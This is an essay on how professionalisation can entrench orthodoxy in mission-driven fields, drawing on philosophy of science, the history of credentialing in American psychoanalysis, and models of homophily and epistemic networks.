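# Ossification in mission-driven fields: how professionalisation can narrow thinking and entrench orthodoxy

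## What ossification means and how a field becomes a profession

Many organised efforts begin with people who share little besides a purpose. The civil rights and nature conservation movements relied at first on volunteers and people with other jobs, as did AI safety, the attempt to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. As such efforts grow, they acquire courses, grant programmes, journals and senior posts. The work usually improves, but it can also become harder for insiders to say that a central idea is wrong. Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued for decades about when and why that happens.

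Four terms recur in that argument. A *mission-driven field* is made up of people and organisations who define their work by an outcome they want to bring about, rather than by a subject they study. Conservation is an example because it aims to keep species such as the tiger from dying out, whereas zoology is the study of animals. *Professionalisation* is the process by which an activity becomes paid work with its own training, standards, careers and bodies that judge who is competent. Charles Darwin worked as a naturalist on private money, but a biologist today needs a doctorate, a post and grants. An *orthodoxy* is the set of assumptions and methods that a field's members expect one another to share, such as cosmologists' assumption that about 27 per cent of the universe's mass and energy is invisible "dark matter". *Ossification* is the state in which an orthodoxy no longer changes when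 evidence or good argument goes against it. The United States Forest Service is a plausible example. From 1935 it aimed to put out every forest fire by ten o'clock on the morning after someone reported it. It kept that policy into the 1970s, although some foresters had argued since before the Second World War that certain pine forests need regular burning.

### Telling ossification from justified agreement

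Long agreement does not by itself show that a field has ossified. The philosopher Currie gives an example from palaeontology in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. For more than a century, specialists divided dinosaurs into two main groups, the bird-hipped and the lizard-hipped. In 2017 a team re-analysed a wide range of anatomical features and drew the basic division in a different place. Critics reran the analysis and recovered the traditional tree, but the data supported it too weakly to decide between the two. The long-held scheme is now open to question because someone produced a serious analysis against it.

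So the useful questions are about what happens when someone disagrees: what evidence would change the field's view, what a member risks by presenting it, and whether anyone still funds work on rival approaches.

Astrophysicists accept dark matter largely because the model that contains it fits several separate kinds of measurement, including the rotation of galaxies and the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Any of those measurements could have come out differently. An assumption that no imaginable result would count against has weaker support, however many people hold it.

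Currie borrows from the philosopher Huw Price the idea of a "reputation trap", in which a respected scientist can lose standing merely by considering a disreputable idea with an open mind. Where dissenters face that risk, an outsider who hears no objections learns very little about whether any exist.

It is tempting to excuse a field that funds no rivals on the ground that its members are confident, and confident people have no reason to look elsewhere. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, argues that this does not follow. Let P be the probability that a search finds a better theory, S the scientific value of finding one, and F the value of having looked and failed. The expected value of the search is then

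P × S + (1 − P) × F.

Someone who trusts the current theory will set P lower than a sceptic does, but should set S higher, because a replacement that beat a theory this good would probably be close to the truth. The sceptic expects the replacement to be overturned too. The believer's F is also higher, since a failed search confirms the existing theory more for the believer than for the sceptic. With invented numbers, a believer might put P at 0.05, S at 100 and F at 10, for a total of 14.5. A sceptic with 0.2, 60 and 2 gets 13.6. If the believer's F drops to 5, the total falls to 9.75 and the sceptic has the stronger reason to search. Dellsén claims only that confidence in a theory does not by itself settle whether to search for an alternative. A minority of astrophysicists work on modified Newtonian dynamics, which changes the law of gravity to do without dark matter.

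A failed search is informative only if the searchers had the money and freedom to succeed, so the question of whether rivals are funded is connected to the question of how dissenters are penalised. The answers alone don't show whether a field is ossified. Physicists who reject funding applications for perpetual-motion machines, for example, are refusing to support a rival view, but they have good reason to.

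### Stanford's argument that professional science became more conservative

The way a field's members organise their work presumably affects how likely the field is to ossify. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, the philosopher Stanford (2015) blames ossification on the changes that made science a modern profession.

Stanford starts from the historical record, in which scientists repeatedly failed even to think of serious alternatives to their theories, including some that the evidence of their day supported reasonably well. There is no obvious reason to suppose that today's scientists are more imaginative. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied in 2008 that we should assess the scientific community rather than individual imagination. Modern scientific communities are much larger and better organised than those of the eighteenth century, and information moves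 through them faster, so together their members may cover far more of the possible theories. Stanford accepts this description of modern science but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the largest changes in how scientists live and work all reduced their freedom to depart from accepted theory.

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, few people earned a living from research. Some had private wealth or an aristocratic patron, and others were paid to teach, practise medicine or preach. Patrons could be a nuisance, but they seldom knew enough to dictate a method or a theory, and their prejudices differed. Once research became a job, a scientist's income came to depend on what colleagues thought of the work, and colleagues, unlike patrons, had many opinions in common. The new professionals also set themselves apart from amateurs by narrowing the range of questions, methods and answers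 that counted as scientific.

They could still choose their own route, because colleagues judged the results afterwards. That changed following the Second World War, when the American government began to support university science through grants for specific projects, which panels of other scientists assess in advance. Vannevar Bush, who made the case for public funding to President Roosevelt in 1945, had hoped to protect "the free play of free intellects", but researchers must now persuade a panel steeped in current theory before they can begin. In a survey of applicants to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research across the sciences, two-thirds agreed that it was unlikely to support high-risk exploratory work because such proposals rarely win good reviews. Experiments on reviewers give some support to that suspicion. Scientists quietly spend money from one grant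 on an untried idea for the next. Stanford concedes this, but points out that the new idea must itself look fundable before long, or the laboratory runs out of money.

Expensive instruments and large teams then added a hierarchy. A senior scientist wins the grants, and students and junior researchers carry out that person's programme while they learn to write fundable proposals. The seniors also have reason to be careful, since a failed gamble harms the juniors' careers too. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports an example from 2003, when the biologist Brandon Ogbunu was choosing a graduate school. A prospective adviser laid out the next ten years by telling Ogbunu to pick a family of viruses, then a related family, then apply for a particular grant.

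Stanford's main statistics come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American funder of medical research. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led an NIH research grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won over half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. These numbers are good evidence that researchers became independent later, but weaker evidence that their thinking narrowed, because longer training or an ageing workforce would also raise the age, and a 42-year-old may be willing to challenge a theory. A survey at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is more relevant. Of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who answered, 31.4 per cent had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their own data did not support it. However, the survey covered only one institution and relied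 on respondents' accounts of how they felt.

Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against the advantages that Godfrey-Smith and Forber describe, and relies on testimony for the rest of the case. The strongest testimony comes from people who ran the system, since rejected applicants always complain. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the NIH, said in 2009 that the system was good at keeping out bad research and probably discouraged transformative research. Stanford shows that the typical scientist's incentive to depart from orthodoxy fell, but nobody has counted the alternatives that scientists considered in 1850 and in 2000. Because the number of scientists grew enormously, the share of unorthodox alternatives could have shrunk while their total number rose.

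Other critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *Realism, scientific creativity, and theory justification*, Cordero defends a careful kind of scientific realism, which holds only that selected parts of successful theories are true, and denies that Stanford's premises undermine it. This dispute is about how far to trust present theories and doesn't challenge the history of grants and laboratories. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, raises an objection that matters more for ossification, arguing that much of the conservatism comes from research itself. People find it hard to set aside the concepts they think with, and all lines of practical work tend to narrow towards their own local objectives. Bedessem's example is Oswald Avery's discovery of the chemical nature of genes. If this is right, a gentleman amateur with no panel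 to please would still have been conservative, and abolishing the panels would remove only part of the conservatism.

### The case for orthodoxy

A good deal of conservatism may also be worth having. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) described scientists as judging a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Requiring plausibility and value encourages conformity, but without a test of plausibility, work by cranks and frauds would swamp the journals. Rewarding originality encourages dissent, and Polanyi thought science needed both pressures.

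Polanyi's own example dates from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. If correct, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi later judged that they had missed nothing. An observer at the time who knew only that physicists were ignoring a sound-looking experiment might reasonably, but wrongly, have diagnosed ossification. Polanyi knew that dismissing implausible results in this way must sometimes suppress good work, and wrote that "these risks have to be taken".

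The defence depends on how scientific opinion forms. No one can judge all of science, but each specialist can judge the neighbouring specialities, and these overlapping areas of competence link up to cover the whole. Scientists therefore hold authority over one another, with no one in charge of them all. Polanyi even held that the number of funding sources doesn't matter, so long as each grant follows scientific opinion. That condition is much harder to meet in a small field, where the same few people hand out the money and shape the opinion.

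In the 1959 essay "The Essential Tension", the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the scientists who overturn a tradition have usually mastered it first. Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools, and each writer had to start again from the foundations. Shared assumptions spare researchers that work and let them study detailed problems. They also produce expectations precise enough for researchers to notice when a result doesn't fit, which is how a tradition generates evidence against itself. *Methodological conservatism and social epistemology* (1994) adds the practical benefits of stability, a sensible division of labour and efficient use of resources, but accepts that other considerations can override a rule in favour of existing theory.

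Stanford has a good answer to Kuhn, drawn from Kuhn's own view that fundamental change depends heavily on people who are young or new to a field. These are the researchers whom large projects place under someone else's direction. A strict apprenticeship does less harm if it ends at 30 than if it ends at 42. Heinze and Münch (2016), in *Editors’ Introduction*, describe the general danger using the organisation theorist James March's distinction between exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the refinement of what one already has. An organisation that only exploits can settle permanently on a second-rate method, because every small departure from it makes things worse. Heinze and Münch think the spread of peer-reviewed funding has most likely strengthened existing lines of research at the expense of new ones.

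### What a mission adds

This debate is about science, where the usual aim is to find out what is true. Mission-driven fields are different, and some of the effects of having a mission are predictable in principle.

One is urgency. If the harm is close, money for a rival approach can look like delay, and in Dellsén's formula a discovery that would arrive too late to help has a smaller S. Another is moral weight, because colleagues may hear criticism of a method as indifference to the people or animals it was meant to protect, which makes it harder to speak up. A third is the difficulty of knowing whether the work succeeds. Conservationists can count tigers, and a falling count is hard to dismiss. Where such a count exists, a mission may even protect against ossification, because people who badly want the outcome have a strong reason to abandon a method that fails. People who try to prevent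 an event that has never happened have no such count. Another year without the event could mean that their methods worked, that the danger was small, or that it had not yet arrived.

Currie discusses that last kind of field, the study of existential risks, which are threats to the survival of humanity or civilisation, including those from advanced AI. These risks are mostly unprecedented, and there is little data on them. Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to those already accepted, from "hot" ones, which jump to distant possibilities. Cold search is efficient when researchers have good reason to think they are already near the answer. When they know little about where good answers lie, cold search can be as risky as hot search, or riskier. Not every researcher has to be a maverick, since cautious people who start from widely different assumptions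 will also cover a lot of ground between them. In a later chapter, Currie calls for standards and incentives that keep existential-risk research pluralistic. Ordinary professional pressures, such as common training and the need for colleagues' approval, tend to make researchers' starting assumptions more alike.

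## Training and credentials: how entry rules select for agreement

In most professions, selection and training run in a loop. A professional body defines what a competent practitioner must know and approves the people who teach it. Those trainers choose students and certify the ones who pass. Some graduates then become trainers and help define competence for the next intake.

Belief can replace skill as the condition of entry at several points in this loop. The definition of competence is usually public, so outsiders can see whether it includes a doctrine. The appointment of trainers is easier to misuse because existing trainers generally control it and can reject an able colleague whose ideas they dislike. Certification is risky when success is hard to measure. An examiner can count how many of a surgeon's patients survive, but an examiner of psychotherapists may have little to judge by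 except whether the student shares the examiner's views.

Even a small bias in certification compounds over generations. Suppose 80 per cent of trainers belong to school A and 20 per cent to school B, all trainers take equal numbers of students, and students adopt their trainer's school. If both groups pass at the same rate, the split stays at 80 to 20. If 90 per cent of A's students pass and only 70 per cent of B's, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 9/7 in each generation, and after five generations B has fewer than 7 per cent of the trainers. B declines at this rate whether its students are worse or the examiners wrongly judge them to be.

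### The physicians-only rule

American psychoanalysis repeated this cycle for most of the twentieth century, and its members recorded their disputes in unusual detail. Sigmund Freud developed psychoanalysis in Vienna as a theory of mind and a treatment in which a patient talks freely several times a week and the analyst interprets unconscious wishes and conflicts. His followers saw themselves as a movement with a cause to defend, which makes them a fair comparison for mission-driven fields, although they also sold a service to private patients.

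Freud did not think that analysts needed to be doctors, but the American Psychoanalytic Association, founded in 1911, came to require it. Hoffman and Zalusky, in *American Psychoanalytic Association*, write that the association already required members to be physicians by 1924, partly to avoid accusations of quackery. The restriction is often dated to 1938, when, according to Hughes in *United States*, new rules limited membership to physicians who had completed a psychiatric residency at an approved institution. That year the association also published national training standards and rejected the authority of the International Psychoanalytical Association, Freud's worldwide body, over American training.

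After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, analysts began to flee, including some "lay analysts" without medical degrees. Thompson, in *The Transformation of Psychoanalysis in America*, describes how the association, which had only 140 members, raised money and found visas for refugees while refusing to accept most of the lay analysts as colleagues. Lawrence Kubie, who chaired the rescue committee, pointed out that the resolutions against training laymen predated the Austrian crisis, but fear of the refugees made them harder to relax. In what Kubie called a "ridiculous panic", members worried that crowds of lay analysts would arrive and train others, and that psychoanalysis would lose its standing among doctors.

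The rule requiring a medical degree let physicians hold any view of Freud, but it still affected what the field could learn. Hoffman and Zalusky argue that it kept out psychologists who might have brought research methods, at a time when medical schools taught little research, and left psychoanalysis with few studies to support its theories. From 1957 the association did admit psychologists of exceptional research talent, provided they did not treat patients. That condition would have protected patients from untested practitioners and also protected physicians' incomes.

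### Training analysts

Beliefs mattered more after a candidate was admitted. The Australian scholar Douglas Kirsner interviewed more than 150 analysts for *Unfree Associations*, a history of the New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles institutes. Reflecting on the book in *Life Among the Analysts*, he traces most of the institutes' trouble to the position of training analyst.

Every candidate at a psychoanalytic institute had to undergo a personal analysis with a senior member called a training analyst. According to *All Psychoanalysis is Local* (Kirsner, 2012), training analysts at one time had to report to the institute on the candidates they were treating. A candidate who doubted the theory was therefore confiding in someone who could affect their career. Institutes later ended the official reports, though Kirsner believes that informal ones continued. Graduates still relied on senior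 colleagues for referrals and could lose income by annoying them. To become a training analyst, a graduate had to spend five years mainly in clinical practice, which ruled out most full-time teachers and researchers.

Candidates may have taken on their analysts' views. Kirsner repeats a recollection by Anna Freud, Freud's daughter, who worked in London. After about two years of analysis, candidates there could choose a course in her father's tradition or one in that of Melanie Klein, a rival theorist, and they always chose the one their own analyst favoured. The story is suggestive, but it was published second-hand and came from the leader of one of the two camps. Candidates may also have picked an analyst whose school they already liked. To separate the two effects, an institute would have to assign analysts at random.

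Kirsner initially expected to blame medicine, but found much the same patterns in non-medical institutes and in those of every theoretical school. Kirsner attributes this to analysts claiming more knowledge than they had. With little public evidence of who was competent, they relied on "anointment", in which authority passes from one analyst to the next like a religious office. Otto Kernberg, who was president of the international association when Kirsner wrote, had complained in 1986 of "an atmosphere of indoctrination rather than of open scientific exploration".

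These are serious criticisms from people who knew the institutes well, but none of Kirsner's four histories covers an institute that had done without training analysts. Perdigao, in *On the APsaA–IPA Relationship*, reports that the French Psychoanalytic Association abolished the position in 1971 and that its candidates complete a personal analysis before their seminars begin. If Kirsner is right, the association's graduates should disagree with their own analysts more often than American graduates do.

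### When belief became the test

In 1941 the New York institute removed Karen Horney as a teacher and training analyst, by a vote of 24 to 7 with 29 abstentions. Horney was a physician, so she met the medical rule. She had challenged Freud's theory of sexual drives and put more weight on culture, and the institute's stated reason was that she was "disturbing" students. A group of dissidents who left the New York society wrote on leaving that "scientific issues cannot be decided by votes", in a letter that Marmor (1973) reproduces.

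Some of Horney's allies later founded what became the William Alanson White Institute, which applied to the national association for recognition in November 1948. Kwawer's *On Longing and Not Belonging* describes the next four years. After the institute applied, the association adopted a rule about where an institute could operate and another requiring endorsements from two existing institutes. The New York institute judged the White curriculum inadequate on the basis of a catalogue. Officials asked for at least four analytic sessions a week and suggested that the psychologist Erich Fromm, who was not a physician, stop serving as a training analyst.

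At a meeting in November 1952, Merton Gill, one of the association's representatives, lost patience. Speaking personally, Gill called the stated objections legalistic and said the association saw itself as "a group of people who believe in a certain kind of analysis". If that was the real reason, Gill said, the applicants deserved to hear it. Two weeks later the institute withdrew. Kwawer is the institute's director emeritus and plainly takes its side, but Gill's words come from the transcript, and Gill represented the association. The association had also applied the geographical rule loosely in Seattle and New Orleans, where it wanted to expand.

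### The lawsuit and what changed

Psychologists broke the physicians-only rule with a federal antitrust suit. On 1 March 1985, four of them sued the association, two New York institutes and the international body. Their leader, Bryant Welch, had trained in both law and psychology. Welch writes in *The Lawsuit* that the defendants argued the case concerned academic freedom. The psychologists presented association documents that discussed "unwanted economic competition", and the judge let the case proceed after finding "more than a hint of economic motive".

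The association's lawyers then argued that it was already admitting non-physicians, who made up almost 40 per cent of the previous year's intake. Welch saw that both sides could save face if the association simply promised to keep doing what it said it was already doing. The association also agreed to pay about $650,000 in legal fees, and the psychologists dropped their claim for damages.

Accounts date the settlement to 1988 or 1989, apparently because the parties reached terms in 1988 and these were approved by 1989. According to Hoffman and Zalusky, the association's institutes would accept psychologists and other qualified non-medical clinicians, its members could teach at outside institutes, and the international body would open its membership to qualified non-medical analysts. Until then the international body had recognised no American training outside the association. Fishkin and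 Mosher's *The Story of American Independence* reports that this exclusive franchise ended, but the association kept the final say over standards in its own institutes. Gifford's *Psychoanalysis in North America From 1895 to the Present* (2005) records that in July 1991 more than 80 per cent of the association's members approved an amendment that let non-medical applicants with the highest degree in their field train without a special waiver. Applicants without a doctorate still needed a waiver.

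Other rules lasted much longer. A 1999 proposal for admitting independent institutes still required four or five sessions a week. The association invited the White Institute to join, with its own minimum of three sessions a week, only after a joint task force reported in 2009 that the differences in training were "relatively minor". Rao and Powell wrote in *From the Board on Professional Standards* that the board, which had overseen the association's training for 70 years, was due to close in June 2017. In an earlier column, they had written that the accompanying reforms would bring "a plurality of training standards" for the first time in the association's history.

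In 2019 Lee Jaffe, the first psychologist to lead the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsaA), issued its formal apology to non-medical colleagues. In *APsaA Apology to Non Medical Psychoanalysts* (2019), Jaffe recalls being refused training at first and having to apply for waivers. Social workers are still underrepresented in the association, making up 8 per cent of its members but more than half of the country's mental health providers (Lazar, *Where Are the Social Workers in APsA?*).

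Welch believes that the lawsuit also opened the field to new ideas. That may be true, but psychoanalysis was losing patients to drugs and shorter therapies in the same years, and a shrinking association has reason to relax its rules even without a lawsuit. Kirsner quotes the analyst Arnold Cooper, who was less hopeful in 2008 and saw "a growing plurality of orthodoxies", each protected by its own leader.

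### Why organisations in a field grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, even when this does not make them work better.

The *coercive* route is pressure from the law or from an organisation that others depend on. The association's demands on the White Institute are an example, because the institute had to meet them to be recognised. The *mimetic* route is copying a respected model because nobody knows what works and copying seems safest. Psychoanalysts in Berlin opened a clinic in 1920 and developed a training of personal analysis, supervised cases and coursework, which institutes elsewhere adopted. Some of this copying was not voluntary, because from 1925 an international committee under Max Eitingon tried to make the Berlin model compulsory.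 DiMaggio and Powell warned that the routes overlap in practice.

The *normative* route is through the professions. People who have learned the same methods from similar teachers take those methods to whichever organisation hires them, and judge the next applicants by them. Employers strengthen the effect by recruiting from the same few programmes, and professional associations by keeping the graduates in touch. DiMaggio and Powell thought this produces a pool of almost interchangeable people. If Anna Freud's account is accurate, the London candidates who adopted their analysts' school would be an example.

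Training produces agreement because graduates don't experience what they have learned as pressure. An institute director who resents a rule may drop it once the regulator leaves, but one who learned it as a student is likely to regard it as good practice. A court can't order training analysts to change their minds about Freud, even though it can strike down a ban on psychologists in a day.

### The defence of credentials

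The usual case for entry rules is that the public cannot tell a competent practitioner from a fraud. Ernest Jones, an early ally of Freud, wrote to him that many men in America were exploiting psychoanalysis for money while knowing almost nothing about it. In medicine, the Flexner report of 1910 exposed such poor standards in American schools that about half of them had to close. Licensing laws still rest on this argument. The *Draft Model Act* (2017), a template for such laws, accepts that licensing restricts competition but states that "the broader interest in public protection" outweighs the restriction.

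An entry rule excludes people whether it protects the public or the orthodoxy, so the number of rejections doesn't show which it protects. The most direct evidence would be how well the excluded people perform when they practise anyway. Researchers could compare outcomes for patients of medical and non-medical analysts, matched for the severity of their problems. If the patients did equally well, the medical requirement was not protecting them. Jaffe rose from rejected applicant to president, but one career is weak evidence about the average applicant.

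One could test whether a field excludes rival views by comparing applicants who have equal qualifications but different theories. Assessors who did not know each applicant's school of thought could regrade the work that the official examiners had graded. If a gap in pass rates disappeared under blind grading, that would point to bias. This method is hard to apply in psychoanalysis because a case report usually reveals the writer's school, and the schools disagree about what good treatment looks like. Patients' later health would be a better measure. Without that evidence, one can still check whether the field applies its rules evenly, which the association does not appear to have done with the White Institute.

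It also matters whether a milder rule would have protected the public equally well. *Chiropractic Antitrust Suit* summarises a 1987 ruling in which a federal judge, Susan Getzendanner, found that the American Medical Association had illegally conspired to destroy the chiropractic profession. She accepted that the doctors were genuinely concerned about scientific patient care, but found that they had not shown that public education or another less restrictive measure would have failed. Psychoanalysts, too, could have used a milder rule by setting the same clinical examination for physicians and non-physicians.

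## Promotion by the like-minded: models of how a worse theory survives

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a mathematical model of a field in which senior people choose their successors. In the model, even a small preference for like-minded candidates can prevent the removal of a false theory when good evidence is scarce. They were checking a claim by the economist Milton Friedman that a shortage of good evidence only slows the removal of false theories.

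The idea came from experiments on flour beetles, which Akerlof and Michaillat recount in *Beetles* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists in Chicago put two species into jars and expected the fitter one to take over. One species always died out, but sometimes it was the fitter one. Beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so a species that pulled ahead tended to stay ahead.

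### How the model works

Every scientist in the model holds one of two theories. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. The share of senior scientists who hold the better theory is σ. Each senior trains students at a rate λ, and the students adopt their teacher's theory for life. A randomly chosen senior then decides whether each student becomes a senior or leaves the field.

A fair judge would look only at the quality of the student's research. Because research involves luck and skill as well as theory, such a judge would still have a probability α of rejecting a candidate who holds the better theory and a probability β of accepting one who holds the worse theory. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β, the chance of rejecting a candidate who holds the worse theory, the field's *power*. The term comes from statistics, where it means a test's chance of rejecting a false hypothesis.

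Real judges also show *homophily*, the tendency to favour people who share their beliefs, and ε measures the strength of this bias. When a judge shares the candidate's theory, α becomes α(1 − ε) if that theory is the better one, and β becomes β(1 + ε) if it is the worse one. When the judge holds the other theory, α becomes α(1 + ε) for a candidate with the better theory, and β becomes β(1 − ε) for a candidate with the worse one.

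Suppose that α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. A fair judge would promote 60 per cent of better-theory candidates and 50 per cent of the others. Biased judges promote them at these rates:

| | Candidate holds better theory | Candidate holds worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Judge holds better theory | 68% | 40% |
| Judge holds worse theory | 52% | 60% |

If only 10 per cent of seniors hold the better theory, nine candidates in ten face a judge who holds the worse one. Better-theory candidates win promotion 53.6 per cent of the time and worse-theory candidates 58 per cent. The better theory's share of seniors therefore shrinks, its next candidates meet even fewer sympathetic judges, and eventually it dies out. If it had started with 30 per cent of seniors, its candidates would have won promotion 56.8 per cent of the time against 54 per cent for their rivals, and it would have taken over.

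The share changes according to the equation

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the better theory's share of seniors grows. J is the promotion rate of better-theory candidates minus that of worse-theory candidates, given the current mix of judges. In the example J is −0.044, so the better theory's share declines. The factor σ(1 − σ) slows the change when almost everyone agrees, and a higher λ speeds it up because more candidates come forward. If each senior trains one student every two years, the better theory's share takes about 75 years to fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. People in the field would see the minority shrink a little each decade, without a purge.

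J rises as σ rises, and the point where it crosses zero is the threshold

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − (α + β)) / ((α + β)ε)].

The term 1 − (α + β) is the advantage that fair judges would give the better theory. The threshold falls as this advantage grows and rises as the bias grows. In the example, the advantage is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.22, so the better theory needs more than about 22 per cent of the senior posts to survive. If fair judges could barely tell the theories apart, the better theory would need almost half of the posts, however small the bias.

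A field can escape the worse theory by raising its power. If fair judges accepted only 40 per cent of worse-theory candidates, power would be 0.6. Even if every judge held the worse theory, better-theory candidates would then be promoted 52 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for worse-theory candidates, so the better theory would prevail from any starting share above zero. Without bias the better theory always prevails, as Friedman expected, and low power only slows the process.

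The same bias helps a field that is already right, which is Polanyi's defence of orthodoxy. In the model, when every judge holds the better theory, candidates who hold the worse one win promotion 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, so bad new ideas disappear sooner.

### Radical mastectomy and other cases

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four historical episodes, of which the one from cancer surgery is the most useful for understanding mission-driven professions. In 1892 William Halsted of Johns Hopkins introduced radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes under the arm, and left survivors badly debilitated. In 1961 George Crile published figures for matched patients at the Cleveland Clinic showing that those who had the radical operation lived no longer than those who had only the breast removed, or only the tumour and some tissue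 around it. In 1968 surgeons still used the radical operation in 86 per cent of breast-cancer surgery.

A large randomised trial did not begin until more than ten years after Crile's paper, and leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed it. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal said that using such trials to choose treatments was playing "scientific Russian roulette" with patients' lives. The results, published in 1981, agreed with Crile's. Mortality was the same, but the survivors of the simpler operation were in much better condition.

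Surgeons' one good reason to doubt Crile was that he had matched patients instead of assigning them to treatments at random. That was a reason to welcome a trial, but they fought it. The way they promoted trainees helps explain why the operation lasted. Trainees qualified by showing that they could perform radical mastectomies, so evidence about whether anyone should perform them did not affect who became a surgeon. Power was low even though a decisive test was possible. Psychoanalytic institutes that insisted on four sessions a week likewise tested whether candidates could deliver the treatment, and learned little about whether it worked.

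Astronomers at first had no decisive test. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, but it won few converts for almost a century because astronomers could adjust the older Earth-centred model whenever an observation failed to fit. From 1609 Galileo's telescopes showed them the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were much harder to explain away, and the Copernican view spread quickly.

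Economics has a similar case. In 1887 the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued that an economy could produce more than people were able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it until the Great Depression made it hard to dismiss.

Bloodletting fits the model less well. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness had a 76 per cent higher death rate than those bled later. Most doctors were unmoved because they thought it wrong to treat an individual on the basis of statistics about strangers. Yet Akerlof and Michaillat acknowledge that bloodletting declined greatly during the century, because doctors adopted new theories of the causes of disease. Doctors gave up a harmful practice without accepting the statistical evidence against it. The four episodes show that the mechanism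 is plausible, but Akerlof and Michaillat chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often it occurs.

### If people change their minds

The model assumes that no senior scientist changes sides. Akerlof and Michaillat take this from Thomas Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up". Modern studies of what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies give Planck some support. But Kuhn also wrote that few chemists took more than a decade to accept that Antoine Lavoisier's theory of burning fitted the facts better than its rival. A generation of chemists cannot retire in ten years, so many must have been persuaded. Chemists could check Lavoisier's theory by precise weighing, however. Where the evidence is poor, fewer scientists will change sides, and the assumption is closer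 to the truth.

The model also assumes that students copy their teachers, as Anna Freud believed the London candidates did. *Beetles* relaxes this assumption by letting a few students defect to the other theory, and then neither theory disappears. If fair judges cannot tell the theories apart at all, and the bias is as strong as in the example, the field can stay stuck with a large majority on either side as long as fewer than about one student in ten defects.

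The trap is far weaker when the better theory has even a modest advantage. With the numbers in the table, it disappears once about one student in a hundred defects, because defectors replenish the minority faster than biased judges can shrink it. This is a serious limitation of the basic model, since most teachers can name a student who disagreed with them. But the recovery is slow. If two students in a hundred defect, and each senior still trains one student every two years, the better theory takes roughly a century to grow from 10 to 50 per cent. That delay may be tolerable in a science, but it is probably too long for a movement trying to save a species.

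In the example without any bias, the worse theory still prevails if its seniors each train more than 1.2 times as many students as their rivals do. A funder could produce that ratio by paying for training places in one tradition.

Outside judges can help a minority reach the threshold. *How a field fixes itself*, an essay in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, applies this idea to economics, where the share of data-based papers in three leading journals rose from 38 per cent in 1983 to 72 per cent in 2011. Many of the new papers used experiments, or natural events that resemble them, to separate causes from coincidences. Government officials evaluating job-training schemes liked these methods because they were easy to follow. Orley Ashenfelter, who had run an evaluation office at the US Department of Labor, later edited the profession's flagship journal and taught some of the most influential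 users of the methods. The essay treats this outside demand as one of several causes, along with the quality of the methods and good luck.

In the worked example, a minority of 10 per cent would survive if about one judge in seven came from outside and held the better theory. Outsiders who held the worse theory would have the opposite effect.

### When nobody is biased

A field can lose a good idea even if all its members judge it fairly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* models researchers who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment currently seems better, then updates that opinion on the results by the rules of probability. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. If the new treatment is better but everyone gives up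 on it, the mistake becomes permanent because no further evidence arrives to correct it.

Zollman begins with four researchers who put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. Suppose it really is better, but both get mildly discouraging results by chance. If all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's bad result, that researcher's estimate would have stayed above one half, and a further experiment might have corrected the error.

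Computer simulations show the same effect in larger groups. Zollman compared networks in which everyone sees everyone's results with rings in which each researcher sees only those of two neighbours. The fully connected groups settled faster but were more often wrong. When ten researchers tested a new treatment that works 50.1 per cent of the time against an old one that works 50 per cent of the time, the fully connected groups reached the right answer in about 89 per cent of simulations and the rings in about 97 per cent. In the ring, a series of unlucky results discourages a few neighbours while others carry on testing.

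*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tested whether researchers should talk to each other less by rerunning the simulations with many other settings. The ring had an advantage only when the problem was hard, meaning that the treatments were nearly equal, there were few researchers and each round produced little data. With six researchers, the advantage was about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and effectively nothing at 53 per cent. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference, full sharing succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing.

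Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that recruiting more researchers or collecting more data is always a better remedy than restricting communication. They also describe related models in which full sharing gives better results, such as one where researchers sometimes test an option they think is worse. A real community would struggle to know in advance which model it resembled.

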